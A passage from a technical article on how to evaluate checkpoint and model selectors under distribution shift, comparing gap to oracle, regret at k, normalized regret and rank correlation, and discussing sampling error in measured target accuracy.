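|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to oracle | 7 points | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Oracle in the top 1 | no | yes | 17% |
| Oracle in the top 2 | yes | yes | 33% |
| Regret at 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 points |

Regret at k assumes that the tests are accurate enough to identify the best model on the list. Testing the whole list also gains little over testing one model if the models have similar accuracies, as they probably will if they are neighbouring checkpoints from one training run.

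### When hit rates and regret disagree

A hit rate counts a miss by a tenth of a point the same as a miss by 20 points, so it can rank selectors differently from regret. It clearly does so in the simulation results of Kim and colleagues. The table shows their averages when the recordings are held-out expert demonstrations. The last column, normalized regret, divides each gap by the difference between the best and worst checkpoints. The off-manifold norm measures how far a predicted action lies from the actions experts took in similar situations. The values for random selection follow from there being 12 checkpoints per run.

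| Selector | Hit rate at 1 | Hit rate at 3 | Hit rate at 5 | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 75% | 95% | 0.082 |
| Off-manifold norm | 25% | 54% | 72% | 0.146 |
| Validation loss | 31% | 59% | 75% | 0.238 |
| Mean squared action error | 0% | 8% | 20% | 0.495 |
| Random pick | 8% | 25% | 42% | not reported |

The validation loss finds the best checkpoint more often than the off-manifold norm at every shortlist length, but its average regret is considerably higher because its misses on two of the eight tasks have very high regret. All three hit rates for the mean squared error are below the random values, so choosing the shortlist at random would work better.

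On a needle-threading task, RACE picked the best checkpoint in nine of ten training runs, and the validation loss did so in three. Their average normalized regrets were nearly equal, at 0.050 and 0.055. Since a correct pick has no regret, RACE's single miss must have fallen short of the best checkpoint by half the distance between the best and the worst. The validation loss's seven misses fell short by about 8% of that distance on average. Someone who will train one policy and deploy one checkpoint might reasonably prefer frequent small misses to a rare large one, but the average regrets don't show this difference.

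The share of choices within 1 point of the oracle suits an engineer who regards smaller differences as unimportant but wants to know how often the selector makes a serious mistake. In the running example, only F is within 1 point, so P fails and Q passes. With a tolerance of 2 points, E would qualify too. Evaluators should fix the tolerance before seeing the results, because changing it can change the results.

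### Normalized regret and the spread of the candidates

Gaps from different tasks are hard to average. One task may have candidates that span 40 points and another may have candidates that span 3, and the first will then dominate the average. Normalized regret puts each gap on a scale from 0 for the oracle to 1 for the worst candidate:

normalized regret = (a* − a_sel) / (a* − a_min)

Here a_min is the accuracy of the worst candidate. The checkpoints' accuracies in the running example span 20 points, so P's normalized regret is 7/20 = 0.35, and the expected normalized regret of a random pick is 7.5/20 = 0.375. If every candidate has the same accuracy, the denominator is zero, and Nakai and colleagues set the normalized regret to zero.

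The denominator depends on the single worst model, which usually nobody would deploy. Suppose a seventh training run collapses to 10% accuracy and P ranks it last. The range grows from 20 to 60 points, and P's normalized regret falls from 0.35 to 0.12, even though P still selects C and F is still 7 points better.

Also reporting the expected gap of a random pick does not fully solve this problem. The collapsed run lowers the average accuracy to 55%, which doubles that gap to 15 points. P had hardly beaten a random pick and now appears to halve the gap, only because it avoids a model that any check on source data would have exposed. An evaluator therefore also has to describe the spread of the candidates' accuracies, for example by listing them or giving the share within a few points of the oracle. Another solution is to remove candidates with poor source accuracy first, as a practitioner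 would, under a rule fixed in advance.

When candidates perform very similarly, normalized regret can instead make a small loss look large. If the best and worst candidates differ by only 1 point, a gap of 0.7 points to the oracle gives a normalized regret of 0.7, although the loss may be too small to matter or even to measure.

Normalization can also change which failure looks worse. On the can-sorting task of Kim and colleagues, the validation loss had a normalized regret of 0.981, so selecting by it nearly always gave one of the worst checkpoints. On the box-cleanup task, the mean squared error had a lower normalized regret, 0.754. But the MMRVs suggest a range of about 15 points for can sorting and at least 25 for box cleanup, so the box-cleanup failure probably caused a larger drop in successful trials.

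The same task has a large effect on the overall averages. The validation loss had normalized regrets of 0.981 on can sorting and 0.698 on making coffee, but between 0.010 and 0.067 on the other six tasks. Over those six tasks alone, its average regret would be 0.038, better than RACE's 0.073. RACE's advantage in average regret therefore comes from avoiding two severe failures. Avoiding them is valuable, but the overall averages, which suggest that RACE has a third of the regret, are a poor guide to what to expect on a typical task.

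### A four-number report on 21 checkpoints

Hazratian and colleagues report four numbers for every selector: ρ, the accuracy of the selected checkpoint, the oracle's accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies. In their main experiment, they trained one ResNet-18 image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs, which gave 21 candidates. The target was CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes.

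All five selectors use only labelled source data. For each class, they connect source images that are close neighbours in the model's internal representation, then measure the resulting graph.

- **Torsion-only** measures the overall complexity of the graph's connections, with lower values counting as better.
- **Ricci-only** uses the average curvature of the graph, which is high when neighbouring images also have similar neighbourhoods.
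- **Fixed GeoScore** combines these two with weights set by hand.
- **Topology-aware fixed** adds a measure of loops and disconnected pieces, again with fixed weights.
- **TopoGeoScore** learns its weights without target data. It looks for a score that stays stable when the representation is rotated or slightly perturbed and gets worse when class labels or features are shuffled.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.1, with signs reversed where necessary so that a positive ρ always means agreement.

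| Selector | ρ | Selected accuracy | Oracle accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torsion-only | 0.913 | 89.75% | 89.75% | 0 |
| Ricci-only | 0.527 | 71.25% | 89.75% | 18.5 points |
| Fixed GeoScore | 0.588 | 86.25% | 89.75% | 3.5 points |
| Topology-aware fixed | 0.904 | 89.75% | 89.75% | 0 |
| TopoGeoScore | 0.945 | 89.75% | 89.75% | 0 |

The gap provides information that ρ does not. Ricci-only and fixed GeoScore have fairly similar correlations, but choosing by Ricci-only gives a gap 15 points larger. TopoGeoScore has the highest correlation, but the checkpoint it selects is no better than the one torsion-only, one of its components, selects, so the learned weights made no difference to someone deploying a checkpoint from this run.

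The three selectors with a gap of zero almost certainly chose the same checkpoint, so they are not three independent successes. All three include the torsion measure, and their chosen checkpoints have the same accuracy as one another on CIFAR-10.1 and on each of five severities of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A random pick has a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of finding the oracle.

The four numbers don't include the expected accuracy of a checkpoint picked at random. Ricci-only's choice shows that the candidates' accuracies span at least 18.5 points, but not how many are close to the top. If accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, a random pick might usually lose only a point or two. If it kept rising, a random pick would lose much more, and a gap of zero would be more impressive. The average accuracy of the 21 checkpoints would help to tell these cases apart.

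The corrupted images also show that a gap can grow without any change in the selector's behaviour. Because TopoGeoScore never sees the target, it picks the same checkpoint at every severity. Hazratian and colleagues report a gap of zero at the mildest severity, 0.14 points at the third and 0.42 points at the fifth. The selected checkpoint stayed the same while the oracle changed. These are therefore five evaluations of one choice. The gaps remain small throughout, which is good evidence that this particular checkpoint was a robust one. (The study also pools the five severities into one set of 105 points, which raises separate problems.)

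### Regret over 26 candidate sets

A gap from one training run describes one decision. Nakai and colleagues instead average normalized regret over 26 candidate sets. Each set contains finished training runs that share an architecture, hyperparameter search and shifted target, and every selector picks one run from it. The sets cover the study's three architectures and both of its targets, the corrupted images and CIFAR-10-P.

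Because the study measures the drop in accuracy, its oracle is the run with the smallest drop, and the worst candidate is the run with the largest. The table lists the main results. "Clean validation" means held-out source images.

| Selector | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval | Top-20% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by weight magnitude | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 | 57.7% |
| Input gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 | 65.4% |
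| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 | 61.5% |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 | 57.7% |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 | 50.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 | 42.3% |
| Random pick | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 | 20.3% |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 | 23.1% |

The random row is the baseline for the others. A random pick gives 0.394 on the scale from 0 to 1, rather than 0.5, because the average run is closer to the best than to the worst. The best selector removes about two thirds of the loss from a random pick. Clean validation accuracy, an ordinary check on held-out source data, removes a little over half, so it provides much of the best selector's improvement.

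Clean validation loss does no better than chance, even though it uses the same held-out images as clean validation accuracy. This may be because a few very confident mistakes can raise the loss sharply without adding many errors.

Each selector picks a single run, so a top-20% hit presumably means that this run is among the best fifth of its set, not that the oracle is among the selector's top candidates. The scaled sharpness measure and clean validation accuracy both hit in 15 of the 26 sets, so the difference in their regret must come from how far down the order their choices fall, either inside or outside the top fifth. The input gradient norm hits most often, in 17 sets, but does marginally worse on regret.

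The order of the leading selectors is very uncertain. Their intervals overlap heavily with the interval for clean validation accuracy, although a proper comparison would use the paired differences between selectors on the same sets. Nakai and colleagues also caution that the intervals are calculated as if the sets were independent, when some share an architecture, a hyperparameter search or even the same trained runs. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

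Two further decisions limit what a practitioner can learn from the table. First, regret is measured on the drop, and the researchers explicitly make no claim about selecting for accuracy. Second, the main analysis includes only runs with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, a threshold the researchers did not fix in advance. This filter makes the drop a better proxy for target accuracy, but it also changes the best and worst candidates, and therefore the scale of normalized regret. It also narrows the range of cross-entropy, which is one of the selectors in the table.

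Nakai and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.005 and 0.020, and with no threshold. The main comparison between families of measures held at both of these thresholds, as it had at the original one. Without a threshold, measures based on gradients during training did better than measures of calibration, although the two families had been practically level in the original analysis. They therefore call the rankings exploratory.

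### Regret as labels come in

When a selection method can request target labels, the gap to the oracle should be measured repeatedly, because it should shrink as labels accumulate. Kay and colleagues measure it after every label when they evaluate CODA, their method for choosing which examples to label. After t labels, the method picks one candidate, and the regret is the difference between the oracle's accuracy on the whole test set and that candidate's. Plotting regret against t shows how many labels an engineer needs to bring it down to an acceptable level.

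To summarize the curve, they add up the regrets from the first label to the hundredth:

cumulative regret = regret after 1 label + regret after 2 labels + … + regret after t labels

Dividing this sum by 100 after 100 labels gives the average gap over those labels. On the shift from paintings to real images in DomainNet126, CODA's cumulative regret is 2.4, an average gap of 0.024 points. Labelling random examples and choosing the model with the fewest errors on them gives 364.8, an average of 3.6 points. This baseline is much stronger than the random pick used above because it uses labels to choose the model.

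Cumulative regret suits someone who might have to stop labelling at any moment, or who already uses the currently selected model while labelling continues. For someone with a fixed number of labels, the regret after that many labels is more useful, and the two measures can differ greatly. CODA's worst result is on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Its cumulative regret there is 2,226.7, six times that of random labelling and the highest of the six methods compared. Yet after 50 labels its regret is 0.4 points, the lowest of the six. At around 70 labels, it selected a model that assigns every sentence to the same class. Kay and colleagues attribute the failure to unbalanced classes combined with strongly biased candidate models.

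On the shift from sketches to clipart, doubling the label budget removes most of CODA's regret, which falls from 4.8 points after 50 labels to 0.5 after 100. The regret of an earlier method, Model Selector, already rounds to 0.0 points after 50 labels.

These curves also provide a rough baseline for judging selectors that use no labels. The median regret over the 26 tasks is 1.9 points with 50 randomly chosen labels and 0.4 points with 50 labels chosen by CODA. If a label-free selector has a gap of 3 points on a similar candidate set, labelling 50 examples would probably be better where feasible. CODA can also run without labels, using only the agreement among candidates, so the start of its curve gives the gap of an ordinary selector based on unlabelled target inputs.

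Another way to present the results is to fix an acceptable gap and count the labels needed to reach it. CODA selected a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of cases, and with fewer than 100 labels in over 80%. Finding the best model takes more labels, and in every group of tasks, several of the methods compared had not found it after 100.

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced Model Selector and evaluated it with the same two targets on 18 collections with more than 1,500 models in total. Compared with the strongest alternative, Model Selector needed up to 94.15% fewer labels to find the best model and up to 72.41% fewer to find one within 1% of the best. Both figures are maxima over the collections, so a typical saving may be much smaller. They are also relative, and an engineer needs the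 absolute number of labels to plan the work.

The choice of tasks also affects these results. Kay and colleagues used WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, but kept only the classification tasks on which the standard validation set led to a regret of more than 1 point. This makes sense for a study of when extra labels help, since there is little to gain where the standard validation set already works. But the average benefit on those tasks overstates what an engineer should expect from buying labels for a new task without knowing whether the standard validation set would have been good enough.

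## Why a high correlation can go with a poor choice

Selector P has a rank correlation of 0.657 with target accuracy and picks a checkpoint 7 points below the oracle. Selector Q has a correlation of −0.143 and picks the oracle. The two measures rank the selectors in opposite order because Spearman's ρ adds up the ranking errors of all six checkpoints, while the gap depends only on which checkpoint the selector scores highest.

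### How far ρ constrains the choice

Suppose a selector picks a candidate although j others are more accurate. That candidate is j places too high, which adds j² to the sum of squared rank differences. If the selector orders all the others correctly, each of the j better candidates is one place too low, which adds another j. No ranking with the same candidate on top can have a smaller sum, so

highest possible ρ = 1 − 6j(j + 1) / ( n(n² − 1) )

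The lowest possible ρ occurs when the selector exactly reverses the order of all the others. For the running example, the limits are:

| Checkpoint chosen | Gap | Lowest possible ρ | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | −0.143 | 1 |
| E | 2 points | −0.429 | 0.943 |
| D | 4 points | −0.657 | 0.829 |
| C | 7 points | −0.829 | 0.657 |
| B | 12 points | −0.943 | 0.429 |
| A | 20 points | −1 | 0.143 |

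P has the highest ρ that a selector choosing C can have, and Q has the lowest that a selector choosing F can have. Neither ρ nor the gap to oracle determines the other. A selector with a ρ of about 0.5 could choose C, D, E or F, and one with a gap of zero could have any ρ from −0.143 upwards.

In a set this small, a high ρ rules out the worst choices. A selector with a ρ above 0.657 cannot have picked A, B or C. In larger sets, a high ρ gives less assurance. With 21 checkpoints, a selector can pick the 11th best and still have a ρ of 0.929. The torsion-only score of Hazratian and colleagues had a lower ρ, 0.913, but picked the oracle among 21 checkpoints.

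The loss can be large even when the selector picks the second-best model. Ye and Zhang (2026) prove this in *PruneShift* for structured pruning, which shrinks a network by removing whole parts of it, such as attention heads. A surrogate score that is quick to compute stands in for the true loss of each pruned network. In their construction, the surrogate swaps the two best options and ranks the rest correctly, so ρ is 1 − 12/(n(n² − 1)), the formula above with j = 1. The difference in loss between the two best options can be arbitrarily large. In terms of accuracy, if the best of 21 models reaches 90%, the second reaches 70% and the rest are worse, the swap lowers the selected model's accuracy by 20 points even though ρ is 0.999.

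Ye and Zhang stress that correlation is still useful, but that a guarantee about the choice needs a further condition. They give one for surrogates that estimate the loss itself. If every estimate is within ε of the true loss, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best, because the surrogate can underestimate the loss of the chosen option by at most ε and overestimate the loss of the best one by at most ε. If the best option leads by more than 2ε, the surrogate will therefore choose it. In the running example, F leads by 2 points, so a selector would always pick F if each of its accuracy estimates were off by less than 1 point. The condition depends on the size of the errors in accuracy points, which a rank correlation does not measure.

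Choosing the candidate with the highest score also tends to select for errors in the score, since a candidate can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated. Overrated candidates are rare in a broad sample of models but much more common among the few with the highest scores. Ye and Zhang therefore measure agreement separately over a broad sample and near the options that the search selects. In a test on OPT-125M, a small language model, the surrogate was in fact more faithful near the selected options in 68 of 75 comparisons. Even so, comparisons of selected options with fixed alternatives on independent data were inconclusive in 24 of 25 cases and favoured the alternative in the other. Good agreement near the top is thus more relevant than good overall agreement, but the quality of the choice still has to be tested.

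### Weak candidates raise the correlation

The candidate set can make a selector look good. Suppose an evaluator adds ten early checkpoints to models A to F, with accuracies from 10% to 46% in steps of 4 percentage points. Half-trained models are easy to tell from finished ones, so assume every selector ranks the ten correctly and places them below the original six. The third selector in the table ranks A to F in reverse order and would deploy A.

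| Selector | ρ on 6 checkpoints | ρ on 16 checkpoints | Gap on either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.657 | 0.982 | 7 points |
| Q | −0.143 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Exact reverse of A to F | −1 | 0.897 | 20 points |

Each selector still chooses the same model, but all three now have correlations that most papers would report as excellent. The sum of squared rank differences is unchanged (12 for P), while n(n² − 1) has grown from 210 to 4,080. Counting pairs shows the same effect. The 16 checkpoints form 120 pairs, of which 60 compare an early checkpoint with a late one and 45 compare two early ones. Only 15 pairs compare two models that anyone would consider deploying.

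Statisticians know the reverse effect as restriction of range: a correlation shrinks when one keeps only candidates with similar scores. Suppose that accuracy follows a straight line in the score plus unrelated scatter. If the line has slope β, the scores have standard deviation σ and the scatter has variance v, then

r² = β²σ² / (β²σ² + v)

A selector may have r = 0.9 over a broad set of candidates. If the evaluator keeps only candidates whose scores vary a tenth as much, β and v stay the same but r falls to 0.20. The selector has not become worse, but the remaining differences in score are too small relative to the scatter to distinguish the candidates. An engineer choosing between finished models usually has a narrow set like this, whereas an evaluation that includes every saved checkpoint uses a broad one.

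Weak candidates also distort normalized regret. The collapsed run at 10% accuracy, for example, lowered P's value from 0.35 to 0.12. In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) propose a version that resists single outliers. It replaces the worst accuracy in the denominator with the lowest accuracy that is not an outlier by the usual boxplot rule, which is to say no more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile. This excludes the collapsed run, so P's value returns to 0.35. When the candidate set includes the ten early checkpoints instead of the collapsed run, none of them counts as an outlier and the value is again 0.12. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure still depends on which candidates are in the set.

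An evaluator can also narrow the range by accident. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compares rules for choosing hyperparameters in domain generalization. For two of its datasets, TerraIncognita and SVIRO, the target evaluation includes only configurations that had already passed a selection. The paper warns that a correlation among those configurations would depend on the earlier selection.

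### Correlations among near-tied checkpoints

Liu and colleagues' near-tied checkpoints are those within 0.5 percentage points of a run's best source accuracy. They show how much of the correlation between source and target accuracy remains among strong candidates. Only runs with at least three such checkpoints were usable. Of the 540 runs, 149 had only one and 85 had two, which leaves 306.

| Benchmark | Usable runs | Mean ρ | Mean Kendall's τ |
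|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 104 of 180 | −0.045 | −0.059 |
| PACS | 128 of 180 | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| TerraIncognita | 74 of 180 | 0.065 | 0.068 |

Source accuracy barely helps to order these checkpoints, but the choice between them still matters. When Liu and colleagues chose from the same groups by a different rule, the new checkpoint was at least one point less accurate on the target in 76 of the 540 runs.

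The researchers caution that these correlations describe the order within the group and do not measure whether a selector finds the best target checkpoint. The groups are also small. Usable groups contain just under six checkpoints on average, and with only three checkpoints and no ties, ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. A single run's value is therefore not informative, but the means are, because they average over many runs. The groups were also constructed from checkpoints with nearly equal source accuracy, and this restricted range would produce low correlations even if source accuracy predicted target accuracy well over a whole run.

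A score that varies more within the group may do better. Liu and colleagues also combined two measures of how trustworthy a model's probabilities are, and correlated the combined value on the source with its value on the target. The mean ρ was 0.513 on OfficeHome but only 0.092 on PACS and 0.114 on TerraIncognita. This correlation concerns the quality of the probabilities, so even the OfficeHome result doesn't show that the score can find the most accurate checkpoint.

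### Different correlations, same checkpoint

A higher correlation can also fail to improve the choice. Among the 21 checkpoints of Hazratian and colleagues, TopoGeoScore had a higher correlation (ρ = 0.945) than torsion-only (ρ = 0.913), but both led to the same checkpoint.

The results on corrupted images distinguish rank correlation from the gap to oracle more clearly, because each selector chooses the same model at every severity and only the models' target accuracies change.

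| Selector | ρ, mildest | ρ, most severe | Gap, mildest | Gap, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torsion-only | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.4 points |
| TopoGeoScore | 0.956 | 0.862 | 0 | 0.4 points |
| Ricci-only | 0.516 | 0.518 | 14.1 points | 22.3 points |

TopoGeoScore has the higher correlation at the mildest severity and torsion-only does at the most severe, although the checkpoints they choose are equally accurate throughout. Ricci-only has practically the same correlation at both severities because the checkpoints' order changes little overall. Its gap to the oracle still grows by 8 points, because its chosen checkpoint's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 48.6%, much more steeply than the oracle's.

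All of this evidence comes from one training run. Broader comparisons also show that a high correlation can go with a poor choice, though less clearly. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* compares selectors that each chose among 64 hyperparameter configurations on eight tasks from VLCS and Office-Home. One selector used accuracy on pooled held-out source data, and another used average accuracy on source domains left out of training. The second correlated better with target performance on Office-Home and worse on VLCS. Over all eight tasks, its average gap to the oracle was 2.06 points, compared with 0.94 for the first. Penalizing configurations whose accuracy varied between the left-out domains reduced the second selector's gap to 1.16 points. These gaps are small for candidate sets in which the best configuration beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points.

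Nakai and colleagues found a case in which measures that correlated with the drop in accuracy were of little use for selecting runs. Measures of calibration kept some association with the drop after the researchers adjusted for source loss and source error. But when they selected runs using two of these adjusted measures, the mean normalized regrets were 0.307 and 0.382, not far from the 0.394 of a random pick, while unadjusted calibration error had a regret of 0.206. The comparison depends on their filter for low training loss, because without it the adjusted measures no longer looked worse than source loss.

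Measures that look only at the top of the ranking can also favor a selector that makes the worse choice. Kwon and colleagues study the choice between 43 vision-language models, which match images with text, when the selector has only a written description of the target task. Earlier studies scored selectors by how many of the five best models they placed in their own top five, and by how well they ordered the models that appeared in both lists. On a dataset of traffic signs, an earlier selector called SWAB scored higher on both measures than the paper's own method, TC-ESR, but only TC-ESR put the best model first. The same thing happens in the running example when we compare top threes. P lists C, F and E, which include two of the three best models, while Q lists F, A and B, which include only one.

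TC-ESR had the lowest average gap over 22 tasks, but an evaluation based on gaps suits it because it chooses models by their gaps on other tasks. A more telling result is that a simple rule, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on other tasks, also had a lower average gap than the earlier methods, which train a model to predict the ranking.

### The case for correlation

A gap of zero can be luck. A selector that picks at random from A to F has a one in six chance of finding the oracle, and Q's ranking of the other five checkpoints suggests that it was lucky. A small change in one score can also change the gap completely, because the gap uses only one chosen model per candidate set. If P's score for C were slightly lower, so that C ranked second, P would pick F. Its gap would fall from 7 points to zero, while its ρ would rise only from 0.657 to 0.829.

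This matters most when there are few candidate sets. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, the correlations use 512 target results, from 64 configurations on each of eight tasks, but each selector's average gap depends on only eight choices. One or two of those choices could easily account for the difference between 0.94 and 1.16 points. Because correlation uses all the results, it can show that a score is informative long before the average gap becomes stable.

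The full ranking also has practical uses. If F is too slow for the available hardware, P's next choice after C is E, with 68% accuracy, and Q's next choice is A, with 50%. An engineer who wants to delete weak checkpoints to save storage also benefits from correct ordering lower in the ranking. In the set of 16, dropping the ten lowest-scoring checkpoints removes exactly the right ones under all three selectors, even the one that reverses A to F, and their high correlations fairly reflect this.

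### Which measure fits which use

Evaluators can report both kinds of measure from the same data, since both need only the scores and the target accuracies. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) reports ρ for the whole ranking, the share of correctly ordered pairs for local ranking, and regret for the choice, over 174 selection tasks. When several models tie for the best score, it uses their average performance. A selector that gave D, E and F the same top score would therefore have a gap of 2 points, which is the expected loss from breaking the tie at random.

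When a method produces a shortlist, regret at k measures the quality of the decision more directly than any correlation does. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) applies it to the choice of training data, where small models produce a shortlist of datasets and a large model is then trained on each one. The comparison uses the best hyperparameters for each dataset at the larger scale, because shortlisted datasets would be tuned this way in practice.

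| What the engineer will do | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the top-scoring model without testing it | Gap to oracle, averaged over many candidate sets | Expected gap of a random pick and the largest gap |
| Test k models and deploy the best | Regret at k | Regret of a random shortlist of k |
| Discard weak models or keep fallbacks | ρ or τ over the whole set | How often the best models were discarded |
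| Choose among finished models with similar source accuracy | Gap within that group | ρ within the group and the spread of target accuracies |
| Tune one hyperparameter | Share of pairs ordered wrongly when only that hyperparameter varies | The worst cases as well as the average |
| Decide whether a new score is worth developing | ρ or weighted ρ over many candidate sets | ρ with the weak candidates removed |

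## Errors in the measured target accuracy

The running example treats target accuracies as exact. In practice, evaluators measure them on a finite set of labelled target images, and another sample from the same target distribution would give slightly different values. These sampling errors can change which candidate counts as the oracle, enlarge gaps and lower correlations.

### The standard error of one accuracy

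Suppose a model classifies a share a of all possible target images correctly. On an image drawn at random, its result is 1 (right) with probability a and 0 (wrong) otherwise, which has a variance of a(1 − a). Averaging m independent results divides the variance by m. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is therefore

SE = √( a(1 − a) / m )

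The evaluator uses the measured accuracy in place of the unknown true one.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the CIFAR-10.1 test set, which has 2,000 images. The oracle in Hazratian and colleagues' experiment had an accuracy of 0.8975 on this set. With all 2,000 images, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8975 × 0.1025 / 2,000) = 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 1.3 points, to each side. Recht and colleagues report nearly the same uncertainty for a wide ResNet with 89.7% accuracy, whose interval runs from 88.3% to 91.0%.

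The error in the checkpoint experiment may be larger. The three different accuracies reported for selected checkpoints (89.75%, 86.25% and 71.25%) are all multiples of 1/400. With 2,000 images, this would happen by chance about once in 125 times, so the evaluation may have used a subset of 400 images. The standard error would then be 1.5 points.

The formula works poorly when there are few test cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred test cases. For example, if a robot policy succeeds in all 30 of its trials, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, the type that Recht and colleagues use, runs from 88% to 100%.

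The examples counted in m must also be independent. In the main CIFAR-10-P test of Nakai and colleagues, each of 10,000 photographs appears as a sequence of 31 slightly altered frames. At 80% accuracy, treating all 310,000 frames as independent gives a standard error of 0.07 points. If a model got all frames of a photograph right or all of them wrong, the standard error would be 0.40 points. The true value lies between these. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate uncertainty by resampling whole photographs.

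A standard error covers only the random draw of images from one target. The wide ResNet scored 95.9% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, 6.2 points more than on CIFAR-10.1, even though Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 by closely following the original procedure for collecting images. Sampling error cannot explain a difference this large, which they attribute to slightly harder images. An engineer faces a similar error if their target images differ systematically from the evaluator's.

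### Two models tested on the same images

Choosing between two models depends on the difference between their accuracies, which evaluators can usually measure more precisely than they might expect from the two separate errors. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let b be the share of images that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

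SE of the difference = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / m )

The formula follows from scoring each image +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right and 0 otherwise. The average of the squared scores is b + c, and subtracting the square of the mean score gives the variance.

Suppose two models have accuracies of 89.75% and 88.75% on the same 2,000 images. Only the first is correct on b = 3% of the images, and only the second on c = 2%. The standard error of their 1-point difference is √(0.0499 / 2,000), or 0.50 points. An evaluator who ignored the fact that both models were tested on the same images would combine their separate standard errors, √(0.68² + 0.71²), and get 0.98 points. The difference is 2.0 standard errors from zero in the first calculation and 1.0 in the second. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes, a difference of more than one standard error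 arises by chance 32% of the time, and one of more than 1.96 arises 5% of the time.

The advantage of the paired calculation over one that treats the two accuracies as independent depends on how often the models disagree. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one model would be right on 19% of the images, and both calculations would give the same standard error. Real models make much more similar mistakes. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* examined 66 ImageNet models in 2020. In every pair, the less accurate model was right where the better one was wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on fewer than 5%. If only the less accurate model is right on 5% of images and only the better one on 6%, their accuracies differ by 1 point, and the standard error of that difference on 2,000 images is 0.74 points. Because the disagreement rate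 varies between pairs, counting disagreements between the actual candidates is more reliable than assuming a figure.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it needs no extra data, and recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the per-example differences divided by √m, where m is the number of examples.

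Even paired comparisons can put the best two candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the accuracies in the running example are the true ones, and an evaluator tests E (68%) and F (70%) on the same 500 images, where exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the images. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and E would beat F in about 7% of such test sets. In those cases, selector Q would show a gap to the oracle even though it had picked the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy.

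### The oracle looks better than it is

The candidate with the highest measured accuracy, the apparent oracle, is usually a good model whose measurement error was also in its favor. The measured accuracy of the truly best candidate equals its true accuracy on average. The apparent oracle's measured accuracy is never lower than the best candidate's measured accuracy, and it is higher whenever another candidate overtakes the best one by chance. On average, the apparent oracle's measured accuracy therefore exceeds the best true accuracy.

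Measurement errors can produce a gap to the oracle even when all candidates are equally good. Suppose 21 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 89.75%, and their measured accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. The highest of 21 such errors is on average 1.89 standard deviations above zero, so the apparent oracle's measured accuracy is on average about 1.3 points above its true accuracy. A selector whose choice doesn't depend on these errors picks a checkpoint whose measured accuracy is on average 89.75%, so its expected gap is about 1.3 points.

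Testing all candidates on the same images reduces this bias. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, all candidates score higher, and this common error cancels out of the gap, leaving only the errors specific to each candidate. If each pair of equally good checkpoints disagrees on a share d of the images, the specific error has a standard deviation of √(d/(2m)). With d = 5% and m = 2,000, this is 0.35 points, and the false gap for 21 checkpoints falls to about 0.7 points.

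| Equally good candidates | False gap, independent errors | False gap, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 21 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves that researchers can compare more classifiers on one test set before overfitting to it if the classifiers make similar predictions. On ImageNet, pairs of models were both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would have been if their mistakes were independent.

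The bias is also smaller when the candidates' true accuracies differ, because a checkpoint 10 points below the best has almost no chance of becoming the apparent oracle. The bias therefore depends on how many candidates are close to the best.

An evaluator can remove the inflation by randomly splitting the test images into two halves, choosing the oracle on the first half, and measuring the accuracy of both the oracle and the selector's choice on the second. Luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the average gap for the 21 equal checkpoints is zero. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses the data more fully.

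With half the images, this procedure has standard errors about 1.4 times as large, and a single estimated gap can be negative. The candidate that scores best on the first half may also not be the true best. The selector is then compared with a slightly weaker reference, which makes the estimated gap to the true oracle too small. The ordinary estimate errs in the other direction, so reporting both gives a reasonable idea of the true gap.

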